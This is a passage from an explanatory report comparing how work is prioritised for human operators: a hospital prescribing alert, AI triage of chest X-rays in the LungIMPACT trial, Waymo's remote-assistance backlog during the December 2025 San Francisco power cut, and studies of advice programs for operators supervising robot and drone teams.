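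Four patients out of 52 is about 8%, but with so few people the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 19%. The other group has no equivalent figure because the researchers counted only delays that the alert had probably or definitely caused. They also did not estimate how many bleeds the alert had prevented. The trial shows that the near-block changed what clinicians did, but Strom and Schinnar accept that the balance of benefit and harm to patients is unclear.

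Some patients do need both drugs. Penn Medicine put the number at about 300 a year in its hospitals and gave some people with HIV as an example. A clinician treating one of these patients could have phoned the pharmacy, following the instructions in the message. But a tired resident may drop the order, intending to return to it later, and then forget.

### AI that moves suspicious X-rays up the list

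Software can also predict which scans are urgent and move them up the list, leaving the rest visible. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes LungIMPACT, a trial of such software at five English hospital trusts. The trial covered 93,326 chest X-rays requested in primary care between July 2023 and December 2024.

A commercial program called qXR checked every X-ray for 29 kinds of finding. The researchers randomly assigned weekdays at each site to be priority days or not. On priority days, the program flagged each X-ray it classed as abnormal so that staff could report on it immediately. On other days, it did not change the order. Staff could see the program's markings on the images on both kinds of day, so the trial tested the effect of the ordering, not of AI help with reading.

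| Median time from X-ray to | Without priority | With priority | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report | 47.0 hours | 34.1 hours | < .001 |
| CT scan, if within 14 days | 8 days | 8 days | .96 |
| Any later CT scan | 53 days | 53 days | .31 |
| Urgent cancer referral | 15 days | 14 days | .13 |
| Lung cancer diagnosis | 46 days | 44 days | .84 |
| Start of cancer treatment | 72.5 days | 76 days | .99 |

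When AI prioritised abnormal chest X-rays, reports came about 13 hours sooner, but nothing later in the process was significantly faster. In UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *AI-driven prioritisation of abnormal chest X-rays*, Nick Woznitza attributes this to the time it takes to tell the patient and then find a CT appointment, a clinic slot and a place on the agenda of a specialists' meeting.

An earlier study by members of the same team supports this explanation. When radiographers reported X-rays immediately and sent patients with suspicious results for a CT scan the same day, the median time to a lung cancer diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32 (p = .03). In LungIMPACT, only 172 CT scans took place on the same day as the X-ray, 88 on priority days and 84 on other days.

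Woznitza and colleagues write that they have shown "conclusively" that priority had no impact on time to diagnosis, which is slightly too strong. If the whole 13 hours had carried through, the diagnosis would have come about 1% sooner. The trial can't exclude a gain that small, because its confidence interval runs from 17% sooner to 16% later, but half a day in six weeks would make little difference to a patient.

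### The X-rays that moved down

If every X-ray takes equally long to read, moving one from tenth place to first shortens its wait by nine readings and makes nine others wait one reading longer. Some patients therefore presumably waited longer on priority days. Woznitza and colleagues give reporting times only for all X-rays together, so the trial doesn't show how long the unflagged ones waited.

The fastest quarter of reports came within 6.6 hours on priority days, compared with 15.8 on other days, and the slowest quarter took more than 93 hours, compared with 99, so even the long waits did not get longer overall. Staff may have read more X-rays promptly when the program flagged them. Or flagged X-rays may have jumped ahead of X-rays left over from ordinary days, since typical waits of one to two days would often have put both on the list together. In that case, the 13-hour difference partly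 reflects delays to the comparison group and overstates the time saved.

Of the 558 people diagnosed with lung cancer, 55 (about one in ten) had an X-ray that the program classed as normal. These people had the most to lose, because on a priority day their X-rays would have gone behind the flagged ones. Radiologists had called 22 of the 55 X-rays abnormal, and those patients were diagnosed after a median of 50 days, compared with 38 days when the program and the radiologist both classed the X-ray as abnormal. These figures combine priority and other days, so we can't tell from them whether losing priority caused any of the difference.

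Many flags also turned out to be unnecessary. The program and the radiology report disagreed about 28,261 X-rays, mostly because the program had marked something that the report had not. Specialists reviewed 26,505 of them and found nothing to act on in 81%. The paper's abstract gives the number of X-rays with something to act on as 6,750, but the categories in its table add up to 4,994. The higher figure appears to include the 1,756 X-rays that nobody reviewed.

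Reordering can save far more time when the scan itself is the emergency and the next step can follow at once. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow* (2026) reports that AI cut the median time to detect bleeding in the brain from 512 minutes to 19 in one hospital study. Results vary, however. *Enhancing Radiologist Efficiency with AI* cites another study of brain bleeds, in which average reporting time in an emergency setting fell only from 75 minutes to 69. It also describes a study of unexpected lung clots in cancer patients, where the wait fell from several days to 91 minutes. That figure covers only clots the software correctly flagged, not any it missed and left at the back of the list.

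### Small regular savings and rare large costs

The radiologists lost around 20 seconds each time they chose for themselves, across several hundred thousand cases a year. Roughly one in 13 of the patients affected by the prescribing block lost up to three days of treatment. Neither study provides a way to weigh a doctor's time against a patient's risk. The losses also differ in how easy they are to detect, because a study of average speed will pick up the small, regular savings from a dictated order long before it includes a rare case where that order is badly wrong.

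The search-and-rescue experiments could easily have missed a rare but serious delay. In the second experiment, the 30 operators with the shortest-first display completed a total of about 510 repairs. If the display caused a serious delay once in every 1,000 repairs, the experiment had only about a 40% chance of including at least one. The hospital researchers found their four delays because they checked for them every month.

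### How a robot operator's job compares

A radiologist with a full queue, like an operator with an all-alarms display, picks the next job from a list and can lose time looking through it. But a scan doesn't change while it waits, and most of what the radiologist needs is in the case itself, so looking through the queue does little to prepare for the next reading. A robot operator may get partly oriented while choosing. The radiologist also has no second task like watching the cameras for victims, and finishing a scan early doesn't put a machine back to work.

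The radiology study is therefore good evidence of the drawbacks of letting operators choose but poor evidence of the benefits. This may be why its result differs so much from those of the robot experiments, where operators who chose from a full list did better than those who used a first-in, first-out display.

The prescribers were more like an operator who knows something the ranking leaves out, such as that a robot is about to run out of battery. Both have to make an extra effort to act on what they know. But the alert blocked the order, whereas the single-alarm panel let the operator select any robot. A panel that locked every robot except the top-ranked one would be more like the alert, but nobody tested one in those experiments.

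Clinicians also get slower feedback than robot operators. An operator can usually see within a minute that a robot is still stuck. When a patient never receives a drug, no alarm goes off on the ward, and any harm may appear days later. The clinicians had little chance to learn how the alert behaved, because the whole group of 985 triggered it about once a day, whereas a robot operator deals with a single-alarm display about once a minute.

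LungIMPACT resembles the robot experiment with unreliable alarms, where operators with better alarms repaired more robots but marked a smaller share of the victims. A better order at the first stage can do little for people who then have to wait at the second, whether for the operator's attention in the experiment or for CT scanners and clinics in the hospitals.

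## Robotaxis that ask remote staff for help

Putting requests in a better order also does little when staff can't keep up with them. On 20 December 2025, a power cut disabled traffic lights across San Francisco, and Waymo's driverless taxis sent requests for help faster than remote staff could answer them.

### How a car gets an answer

Much of the public information about these staff comes from letters that seven companies wrote to US Senator Edward Markey in early 2026. At most of the companies, staff advise the vehicle but do not drive it. Interiano (2026) explained in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that staff at Aurora, a driverless-truck company, suggest what a truck should do, and the truck follows the suggestion only if it can find a safe way to do so.

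Waymo's letter to Markey describes a similar arrangement. A car sends a request when a situation is ambiguous and more context might help, even if it could carry on alone. Some requests are simple, such as checking whether the car is clean or occupied, while others need an agent to suggest a path around an obstacle. According to Waymo, agents answer in seconds on average, and the car resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent replies. The car can also reject a suggested path or delay taking it, for example until a cyclist has passed.

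Help from remote staff doesn't always prevent mistakes. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by the Office of Senator Markey, cites a case in which federal investigators found that a Waymo car had relied on incorrect information from a remote agent and illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out.

Waymo's letter links to videos of the agents' tools but doesn't describe the screen. Staff at Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, can see and hear what the car's sensors pick up and see its planned next action. Motional's staff can access only the sensors and cameras that cover the outside of the car.

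A more senior team at Waymo handles collisions, police and towing. Its members can also prompt a car stopped on a fast road to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph, though as of February 2026 they had done this only in training. Tesla gives its remote staff more control. They can change a car's path, nudge it forwards or backwards and, as a last resort, drive it themselves at up to 10 mph.

### Who picks the next car

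At Waymo, software assigns each request to an available agent trained for that type of request, so agents don't choose which car to help. After answering, the agent returns to a pool to wait for the next request. The letter doesn't say whether agents can see the other requests waiting, or how the software ranks requests when all the agents are busy.

Tesla's staff monitor the queue of requests but connect to a car only when the software assigns them to it. They seem to know which cars are waiting but can't choose between them, as in the "assigned" version of the experiment proposed earlier. Tesla's letter gives no response times or error rates, so we can't tell how well this works.

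Being unable to choose what to handle next probably matters less to a Waymo agent than to a search-and-rescue operator. The agent doesn't look after the same cars over time, so they don't have to keep track of a team, and they have no second task, like marking victims, that a request could interrupt. But they still have to get oriented to an unfamiliar street with every request.

### How many cars each agent covers

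Waymo treats its ratio of agents to cars as confidential, but its *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a fleet of 3,000 cars and about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time, or about 43 cars per agent. This figure is rough because some of those cars will be parked or charging, and not every agent can answer every type of request.

The cars make more than 400,000 trips a week, or about 34 trips for each hour that an agent is on duty. If every trip produced one 30-second request, agents would be busy for 17 minutes of each hour; with three requests per trip, that would rise to 51 minutes, and cars would often have to wait. All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their vehicles ask for help, so outsiders can't tell which is closer to the truth.

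### The power cut of 20 December

A fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask an agent to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi services, that its cars wait until an agent has dealt with the request. Most of the requests described in Waymo's letter to Markey resolve themselves if agents are slow, but these could leave a car standing at a junction.

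Waymo's filing and a reply from the city, SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), give the main events:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | First traffic lights go dark |
| 2:20 pm | Fire crew reaches the substation, finds a Waymo car blocking traffic and has to move it |
| About 3:00 pm | Waymo begins recalling cars because some of its own sites have lost power |
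| About 5:00 pm | Confirmation requests rise well above normal |
| 5:14 pm | Dispatchers send out an ambulance, which a stopped Waymo car delays by 40 minutes |
| 5:43 pm | Dispatchers phone Waymo about a car blocking a fire crew, and are still on hold ten minutes later |
| About 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its ride service |
| 6:00 to 8:00 pm | Reports to the city about driverless cars reach their peak |
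| Next day | Waymo resumes service except where the power is still out |

Waymo said that the surge in confirmation requests created a backlog, which left some cars waiting at dark junctions for an answer. In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company wrote that it had introduced these confirmations as a precaution early in its deployment, that they had worked in smaller outages, and that it was now adapting them to the size of its fleet.

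The backlog can't explain everything, because the car at the substation was in the way more than two and a half hours before the surge, when Waymo says its cars had no notable problems with dark traffic lights. City dispatchers also began phoning Waymo at about 3 pm. Lost connections may have contributed, since Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the outage also knocked out mobile networks. Waymo's answer to the commission doesn't mention lost connections.

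### How much traffic the cars blocked

Waymo at first withheld its figures as trade secrets, then gave some of them to the commission. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars were in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. Many of the cars must have stopped more than once, but some accounts, including KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), reported the stops as more than 1,500 stalled cars.

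Some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if every long stop had been at a dark signal, fewer than a quarter of those crossings would have involved a long stop. In over 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself, so people had to move at most 64 cars.

These numbers don't measure how serious the stops were, because a three-minute stop counts the same as an hour-long one. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo's representatives declined to say how long the cars had blocked traffic, according to SFCTA, the county's transport planning agency.

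The city's records cover fewer incidents but show more of their effects. They list 42 incidents with driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, a stopped Waymo car blocked public transport, and one transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. Emergency crews recorded that they had moved cars in at least four incidents, while Waymo knew of only two such cases. The city thinks its figures are too low, because staff put their normal duties ahead of recording problems. It also acknowledges that the cars' effects are hard to separate from those of the power cut.

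### How a backlog grows

A modest overload can quickly turn into long waits, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose ten agents each take 30 seconds per request, so together they answer 20 a minute. On a normal evening, 16 requests arrive each minute and the agents keep up. During a blackout, 24 arrive each minute, so the backlog grows by four a minute. After 55 minutes, roughly the time between the surge and Waymo's suspension of service, 220 cars are waiting.

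Now suppose that two of the 24 requests each minute are urgent, because the car is blocking an ambulance or a bus. The software could handle requests in order of arrival or put the urgent ones first:

| After 55 minutes | In order of arrival | Urgent requests first |
|---|---|---|
| Cars waiting | 220 | 220 |
| Wait for a new urgent request | 11 minutes | A few seconds |
| Wait for a new routine request | 11 minutes | About 12 minutes |

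Ranking helps the urgent cars a great deal and delays the others by only about a minute, but 220 cars are still waiting. Answering short requests first would leave fewer cars waiting but would not reduce the agents' work.

Waymo would need two more agents or a sixth fewer requests to stop the backlog growing. After requests return to normal, the ten agents clear only four more requests per minute than arrive, so the backlog takes another 55 minutes to disappear. That might be one reason reports to the city peaked after Waymo had suspended service. Another is that the cars still had to finish their trips and drive back through dark junctions.

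The illustration is too simple because it leaves out the fact that a waiting car doesn't send new requests from other junctions. The real backlog would grow more slowly as more cars stopped, and it could never exceed the number of cars on the road. This limit, which also applies to a robot team, exists only because stuck cars can't send new requests.

Small delays also matter more when staff are overloaded. In Crandall and colleagues' experiment, computer-picked robots took operators an extra 1.6 seconds. If each request took the ten agents that much longer, they would answer 19 a minute instead of 20, and the backlog would grow by five a minute instead of four.

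### What the ranking would have to know

The software can put urgent cars first only if it can identify them. Most of the extra requests on 20 December came from cars at dark traffic lights, so a ranking by type of request would have given them all the same priority, much like the high-priority alarms at Milford Haven. A car may not be able to detect that the vehicle behind it is an ambulance on its way to a patient.

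The emergency dispatchers did know, but they had to report it through a separate queue. They made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for emergency crews, totaling two hours and 36 minutes. They spent most of that time on hold, and one person stayed on the line for 53 minutes. So dispatchers had to wait behind other callers to give the information that should have moved a car to the front.

Waymo had some warning of this. During an emergency the previous June, dispatchers needed five calls and 38 minutes on the phone, and according to the city, Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text.

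The right order can also depend on where the cars are. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, noted in a comment on images of robotaxis blocking one another that clearing such a jam may require freeing particular cars first. If three cars stand in a line, answering the third car's request achieves nothing until the first car has moved. A system that treats each car separately can't take this into account. Wang and colleagues proved a similar limit for questions from AI agents.

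Waymo said at the March hearing that it had created what SFCTA calls a "triage-type" system for prioritising operational issues. SFCTA doesn't explain what the system ranks or whether it covers the cars' own requests for help.

### Fewer requests or more staff

Waymo's main change was to reduce the number of requests. It can now mark a region as having a blackout. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) reports a manager's explanation at the hearing that cars there then don't need to contact an agent about dark traffic lights. This addresses the cause of the backlog and should work well in a similar power cut.

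Having cars stop asking for confirmation has the same weakness as suppressing expected alarms in a refinery. Waymo reported that police had to direct traffic by hand at some junctions that evening. Human judgment may be most useful there, but the car must recognise an officer's signals by itself.

The company also set up an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dead traffic lights. In the illustration, bringing requests back to normal after ten minutes would leave a backlog of only 40, which the agents could clear in another ten minutes. An alert helps only if someone acts on it quickly. On 20 December, according to The Voice of San Francisco, Waymo didn't immediately pause its service or cancel trips in progress because its protocol was to get passengers to their destinations.

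Waymo said it had improved its staffing for major incidents but wouldn't tell the hearing how many people it had added. About half of its remote agents work in the Philippines, and one supervisor objected to relying on them. Their location makes almost no difference to a backlog. By Waymo's figures, a signal takes about a tenth of a second longer each way to reach them than to reach agents in the United States, while cars in a backlog wait for minutes. Whether they know American road rules is a more reasonable concern, especially after the school bus case.

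Other companies describe further ways to deal with overload. Zoox monitors how busy its staff are and can take robotaxis out of service, call in more staff or transfer work to another centre. Aurora requires its trucks to stay safe if nobody answers a request for help, for instance by pulling off the freeway. A similar rule would help a robotaxi at a dark junction only if it could pull over without blocking the street.

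All these measures depend on someone having foreseen the problem. Marking a blackout won't help much if an earthquake also blocks roads and brings down mobile networks. Philip Koopman, an autonomous vehicle specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should demand some proof that the cars can handle an earthquake. That seems reasonable given how common ordinary power cuts are.

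### Investigations and rules in 2026

Markey's office reported in March 2026 that no federal standards governed remote assistance. On 31 March, Markey (2026) asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration to investigate remote assistance, and he planned a bill to set standards for signal delay and for the location and qualifications of staff. Limits on signal delay would not have prevented the December backlog, because they don't cover the time a request spends waiting for a free agent.

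California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted revised rules for driverless vehicles on 28 April. Companies must report more data, including cases where a vehicle becomes immobilised, according to Covington's *California's new AV rules open door to heavy-duty deployment* (2026). Since 1 July, police have also been able to issue a notice when they see a driverless vehicle apparently break a traffic law, and the company has 72 hours to respond.

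AB 1777, a 2024 state law, sets the clearest limit on response times. From 1 July 2026, it requires companies to run a phone line on which emergency crews can reach a human operator within 30 seconds. The average call on 20 December lasted about ten times that long. But the limit doesn't cover requests from cars, and a company could answer every call on time without the car moving.

On 1 March, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance responding to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas. By August the company was deploying cars in 15 US cities, and The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reported that the cars kept meeting situations they weren't prepared for. Expanding to more cities may lead to more unusual requests for help, though Waymo says that its cars need help less often per mile as the software improves.

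In November, the DMV ordered Waymo to stop driving on California freeways because of an "imminent hazard", according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). Waymo said the order followed encounters with construction zones on Highway 101. By Waymo's account, the immediate problem was how the cars handled the road, not how long they waited for an agent.

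The revised rules let the DMV respond to overloaded remote staff without setting a staffing ratio. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* lists fleet size among the things the DMV can restrict when public safety requires it. A smaller fleet sends fewer requests, so a limit could keep a surge within what the staff can answer. To set a sensible limit, the DMV would need to know how often the cars request help and how long each answer takes.

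## Advice programs that model the operator

Waymo's software assigns each request to an agent, who has no say in the choice. A program can instead recommend the action it predicts will help most and let the operator decline, but it must then also predict how the operator will carry out the action. In 2015, Rosenfeld, Agmon and colleagues tested such a program in *Intelligent Agent Supporting Human-Multi-Robot Team Collaboration* with 44 people, each supervising ten search robots. Their longer 2017 article with the same title added a simulated warehouse.

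In both tasks, operators had a list of every alarm in order of arrival. The program's single recommendation appeared separately on the screen and played as a voice message in their headsets. Operators did better with the advice in both tasks, which is the clearest evidence from the robot studies that optional advice can raise performance.

### How the program values an action

For each action the operator could take next, the 2017 program estimates how long the operator will need and how productive the robots will be during the action and after it. For one piece of advice in the warehouse, the calculation comes down to:

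value = C × R₁ + (T − C) × R₂

C is the time the operator needs, and T is the time left in the session. The program expects the robots to complete R₁ orders per minute during the action and R₂ after it. The full formula also allows for uncertain results and can give later output less weight, but the researchers used neither feature in the warehouse.

In a made-up example, a product has fallen on the warehouse floor and another robot is waiting for a command:

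| Action | Time needed | Orders per minute during | Orders per minute after | Value with 10 min left | Value with 1.5 min left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear the fallen product | 1 min | 1.0 | 2.0 | 19.0 | 2.0 |
| Send off the waiting robot | 0.1 min | 1.5 | 1.6 | 16.0 | 2.4 |
| Do nothing | – | 1.5 | 1.5 | 15.0 | 2.3 |

The program recommends clearing the product when ten minutes are left, but with a minute and a half left, clearing it would be worse than doing nothing. The robots have to keep away while the operator works, and there would be too little time to make up the loss.

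The researchers estimated the output rates from 150 hours of simulated sessions without an operator. They used the average times of 30 students for the time needed, because they found no characteristics that predicted how long a particular person would take. The program therefore models an average operator and gives slow and fast operators the same advice in the same situation. Rosenfeld and colleagues note that it could give personal advice if it had data on each person.

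A one-step version values each action by itself. The two-step and three-step versions assume the operator will then take the best next actions, so they can recommend something that helps only later, such as unloading the last product for an order that still needs packing. Looking further ahead quickly increases the amount of computation. The warehouse had 520 possible actions, which would make about 140 million sequences of three. The program considered only actions that were possible at that moment, but it still could not calculate four steps in real time.

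For the search task, the advice program was meant to shorten the expected time until a robot found the next object. In the 2015 article, the program multiplies this time by γ to the power of C, where γ is slightly less than 1 and C is the action's duration in seconds, and recommends the action with the lowest result. This discount wrongly favors longer actions, because it lowers their results more. With γ set for a 40-minute mission, an action that takes 60 seconds and leaves an expected wait of 51 seconds scores 49.7, narrowly beating one that takes 10 seconds and leaves a wait of 50 seconds, which scores 49.8. The distortion is small, and the 2017 formula avoids it by counting what happens during the action.

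### Search and rescue with advice

Operators had to find green objects, which stood in for victims or fires, and confirm what they were. The robots explored by themselves and alerted the operator when they got stuck, lost a sensor or detected a possible object. Each operator did the task twice, a week apart, once with advice and once without, and the researchers varied which came first. They paid operators for each object but not for following advice.

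| Average per session, without → with advice | Simulated office | Simulated factory yard | Real office |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and session length | 16, 40 min | 16, 40 min | 12, 15 min |
| Objects found | 31.2 → 37.7 | 30.1 → 34.1 | 7.0 → 14.1 |
| Area covered, in square metres | 462 → 529 | 845 → 1,144 | 305 → 462 |
| Robots' idle time, in seconds | 1,860 → 1,540 | 1,455 → 1,053 | 3,244 → 2,720 |
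| NASA-TLX workload | 62 → 55 | 61 → 57 | 62 → 55 |

People found significantly more objects with advice than without it in all three settings (p < .001), and 40 of the 44 people individually found more. Workload fell in each setting, but none of the drops was significant at the .05 level.

Faster answers to alarms can't explain most of the gain. In the real office, idle time exceeded the length of the 900-second session, so it must be a total for the ten robots, which had 9,000 robot-seconds between them. Advice raised their working time by 9%, from about 5,760 to 6,280 robot-seconds. But the robots covered 51% more ground and found twice as many objects, so they evidently used their working time better.

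The content of the advice may be the reason. Besides recommending which alarm to answer, the program could suggest moving a robot to a better position or spreading out robots that were too close together. Operators without the program could have made the same moves, but no alarm prompted them to. The experiment therefore shows that good suggestions help, but not how much of the benefit came from ranking the alarms. A program that recommended only the next alarm might have helped much less.

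This may also be why Crandall and colleagues found no significant gain from their Guided display, which highlighted robots without showing the operator what to do with them. Their study was small, though, and could have missed a gain.

The largest gain came with real robots. Rosenfeld and colleagues did not expect this, since they had trained the program on simulated robots that never broke down. They suggest that people felt more pressure with real robots, and some participants said they had been afraid of damaging the machines. That is plausible, but only 12 people used the real robots, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

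Operators followed more than 95% of the advice, and nobody turned the program off, although everyone knew they could. An action counted as following advice if the operator took it while the recommendation was on the screen, so the figure includes actions they would have taken anyway. Even so, forcing people to follow the same advice would probably have changed few of their actions. The option to decline may have made them more willing to listen, as it did for people using adjustable forecasts, but the researchers did not test a version without that option.

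### Better advice that people followed less

In the warehouse, ten robots brought shelves to packing stations. One operator unloaded the products, packed the orders and dealt with breakdowns. A session lasted 12.5 minutes and included 26 orders. The researchers made three comparisons, each with 30 new students:

| Comparison | Orders packed | Share of advice followed | NASA-TLX workload |
|---|---|---|---|
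| No advice and one-step advice | 22 and 24 | – | 50 and 55 |
| One-step and two-step advice | 23.8 and 25 | 91.6% and 80.6% | 55 and 53 |
| Two-step and three-step advice | 18.4 and 21.2 | 98.6% and 98.4% | 47 and 48 |

The first two comparisons used only each person's second session, so each compared groups of 15. The first two rows of workload scores come from pooled averages for each version. All the differences in orders packed were significant at p < .05, but none of the differences in workload were. Workload was, if anything, slightly higher with one-step advice than with none, so the two tasks together give little reason to think that advice makes the job feel easier.

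Students with two-step advice packed more orders than those with one-step advice but followed less of the advice (p < .05). Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest that people may not have understood the reason for a recommendation when its benefit depended on a later action. The third comparison casts doubt on this, because students in that comparison followed nearly all the advice, including the three-step advice. Unlike the earlier groups, they were not computer scientists, and they faced a different series of orders and breakdowns. Either difference could explain why they followed so much of the advice.

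A program that people obey more often is therefore not necessarily better. A more extreme example is the group of 30 students who supplied the time estimates. They got advice in order of arrival, and the researchers paid them one shekel for each order and half a shekel for each piece of advice they followed. Every order required at least two actions, one to unload and one to pack, so students could earn as much from following advice as from completing orders. They packed fewer than eight orders on average, compared with 22 in the later group that had no advice.

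The later students were in their second session and were not paid to obey, so the gap doesn't show how much harm the order-of-arrival rule caused. But the result is a warning for employers who might reward staff for following a program's recommendations.

### Learning which robot an operator would pick

Rosenfeld and colleagues' program needs an estimate of how productive the robots will be in every situation. In *Scaled Autonomy*, Swamy, Reddy and colleagues (2019) tried to avoid needing that estimate by learning from the operator. Their program is trained on data from a person managing a few robots to predict which situations make that person take over. It then chooses which robot the same person should control when there are too many to watch.

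The program assumes that the operator gives each robot a score, φ, for how useful it would be to take control of it. The chance of picking robot i is:

P(i) = e^φ(i) / (e^φ(1) + e^φ(2) + … + e^φ(n))

This is the Luce choice model, named after the psychologist R. Duncan Luce. Suppose three robots have scores of 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. The probability that the operator picks a robot is its exponential divided by this sum, which gives 67% for the first robot, 24% for the second and 9% for the third.

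The program can't directly observe the scores behind the operator's choices, so it infers them from the choices. It uses a small neural network to turn a robot's situation into a score, and adjusts the network to make the operator's actual choices as probable as possible. When the team grows, the program scores every robot and presents the one with the highest score to the operator.

A simpler method would learn to recognise situations in which the operator takes over and treat all others as harmless. But an operator who sees two robots in trouble can help only one of them. The simpler method would treat the other robot's situation as harmless, whereas the Luce model treats it only as less urgent. Swamy and colleagues compared the methods in a simulation where another program played the operator, so they knew the true scores. After learning from teams of four robots, the Luce version picked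 the correct robot out of 12 in 79% of cases, compared with 32% for the simpler method.

The Luce version assumes that each robot's score depends only on its own situation, so it can't learn that an operator prefers to free one robot first because it is blocking another.

### Twelve people with twelve robots

In the user study, 12 people guided robots through a video game with hazards to avoid and health packs to collect. Each participant first drove one robot, and the robots learned to imitate that person's driving, though imperfectly. They then managed four robots while the program recorded which one they chose to drive. Finally, they managed 12 robots, once choosing freely among them and once with the program switching them to the top-scoring robot every 15 time steps.

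Teams scored significantly higher with automatic switching (p < .001). However, the statistical test appears to have treated the trials as independent evidence instead of comparing 12 people, which makes the result look more certain than it is. The study also didn't test switching people to robots at random or in a fixed rotation, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the learned scores and how much from sparing participants the work of watching 12 pictures and choosing.

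Participants rated the task easier with automatic switching (4.5 out of 7) than without it (2.9). They also felt more successful, but that difference mostly disappeared once the researchers showed them their scores (p = .37). An operator's impression of how much an aid helped may therefore be a poor guide to its value.

This program switches between robots automatically, and the participant has no say in the switches. Swamy and colleagues had also piloted an advisory version, which kept all the robots on the screen and highlighted the recommended one. Participants tended to find the suggestions confusing and preferred automatic switching. In Crandall and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, most people preferred the highlighting.

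Differences between the tasks might explain the disagreement. A RESCU operator had a map of the whole team and only occasionally had to command a robot. Swamy and colleagues' participants steered with arrow keys in a fast game, where reading and acting on a suggestion took time away from driving. Their robots were also in separate copies of the game, so losing sight of the others mattered less than it would in a shared building. But Swamy and colleagues give no figures for the pilot, so it is weak evidence against advice.

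### When the operator's own choices are poor

A program that learns from an operator can also learn the operator's mistakes. Swamy and colleagues acknowledge that if a person's scores are poor, their method can do no better than those scores allow.

An operator's occasional slips should do little damage, because the program learns the operator's scores and then always picks the better robot. If an operator scores one robot a point higher than another, the operator has a 73% chance of picking the better one under the formula. The program can also check 12 robots at once, which removes the mistakes an operator makes by not looking at every robot.

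Consistent mistakes are different because the program learns them. If an operator always helps the robot nearest the goal while others run into hazards, the program learns to do the same with a larger team. It would also have learned to send robots into the building too late from the RESCU operators who kept doing so. More data from the same person wouldn't correct this, because the program would only copy the mistake more accurately.

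Choices that work well with a small team may not suit a larger one. An operator with four robots may have time to guide each one carefully to its goal, but with 12 it may be better to abandon a slow robot and save two others. Swamy and colleagues leave this problem to future work. A designer could check for it by simulating the learned choices with a large team and comparing the results with those of a simple rule, but this would require a measure of success, which the method was designed not to need.

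Rosenfeld and colleagues' program is less exposed to this problem because it learns how long people take to perform an action, not which action they prefer. Its weak point is its estimate of what the robots will achieve after the action. If that estimate is wrong, even a highly skilled operator will get bad advice.

### A schedule with limits on the operator

Neither program limits how often it redirects the operator. Yao and Zhang's *Optimal Real-time Scheduling of Human Attention for a Human and Multi-robot Collaboration* (2020) builds some human limits into the calculation. The operator can help only one robot at a time and must finish with it before starting on another, which Yao and Zhang expect to reduce workload.

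The schedule must also keep the operator's trust in each robot within set bounds. Trust at each step depends on its previous level and on the robot's current and previous performance. A robot's performance improves while the operator helps it and declines while it works alone, so leaving it alone too long could push trust below the lower bound. When several robots request help at the same time, the computer looks for the order of helping them that maximizes their total performance within all these limits.

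Yao and Zhang tested the method only in simulation. Each job takes a set time whatever the operator did before it, so the schedule avoids interruptions but doesn't count the time the operator needs to get oriented to the next robot. The researchers would have to measure how a real operator's trust changes before anyone could use the bounds in practice.

### Advice for a team of drones

In *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration*, Barr, Levy and colleagues (2025) tried to improve on the earlier advice program, which three of them had helped to build. They objected that it had learned from robots that never broke down or needed an operator. Such training could give poor estimates for drones that often need help. *HECTOR* (2026), a paper on coordinating robot fleets, still describes the question of when and how operators should step in as a central bottleneck.

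Recording enough real operators would be expensive, so Barr and colleagues made artificial records from a few real ones. They changed some of the actions in a person's record and simulated what would have happened, using that person's average speed and accuracy. For example, if the person had checked a possible victim, in an artificial record they might deal with a stuck drone instead. A second program learned from both kinds of record how much each action was likely to help.

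Each operator in the trial searched a simulated town with six drones, in two missions with advice and two without. Half had the advice first. The program showed up to three recommended actions, which operators could ignore. Operators found significantly more targets with the advice.

As in the earlier search task, the program could recommend actions that no alarm had prompted. It could, for example, suggest changing how confident a drone had to be before it reported a possible victim, which operators rarely did without the program. Requiring more confidence means fewer false alarms but more missed victims. Such advice can reduce the number of alarms as well as rank them.

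The advice did not noticeably reduce workload. According to the appendix to *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration*, the average NASA-TLX score was 57.5 with the program and 58.9 without it, which was not a significant difference. Frustration was about the same, at 47 with the program and 46 without.

The recommendations added to what operators had to read. In a preliminary experiment, Barr and colleagues put them in one tab and the drones' alerts in another. Operators felt pressed to answer the alerts and often missed important recommendations. The researchers then put both in a single list, using a different colour for each.
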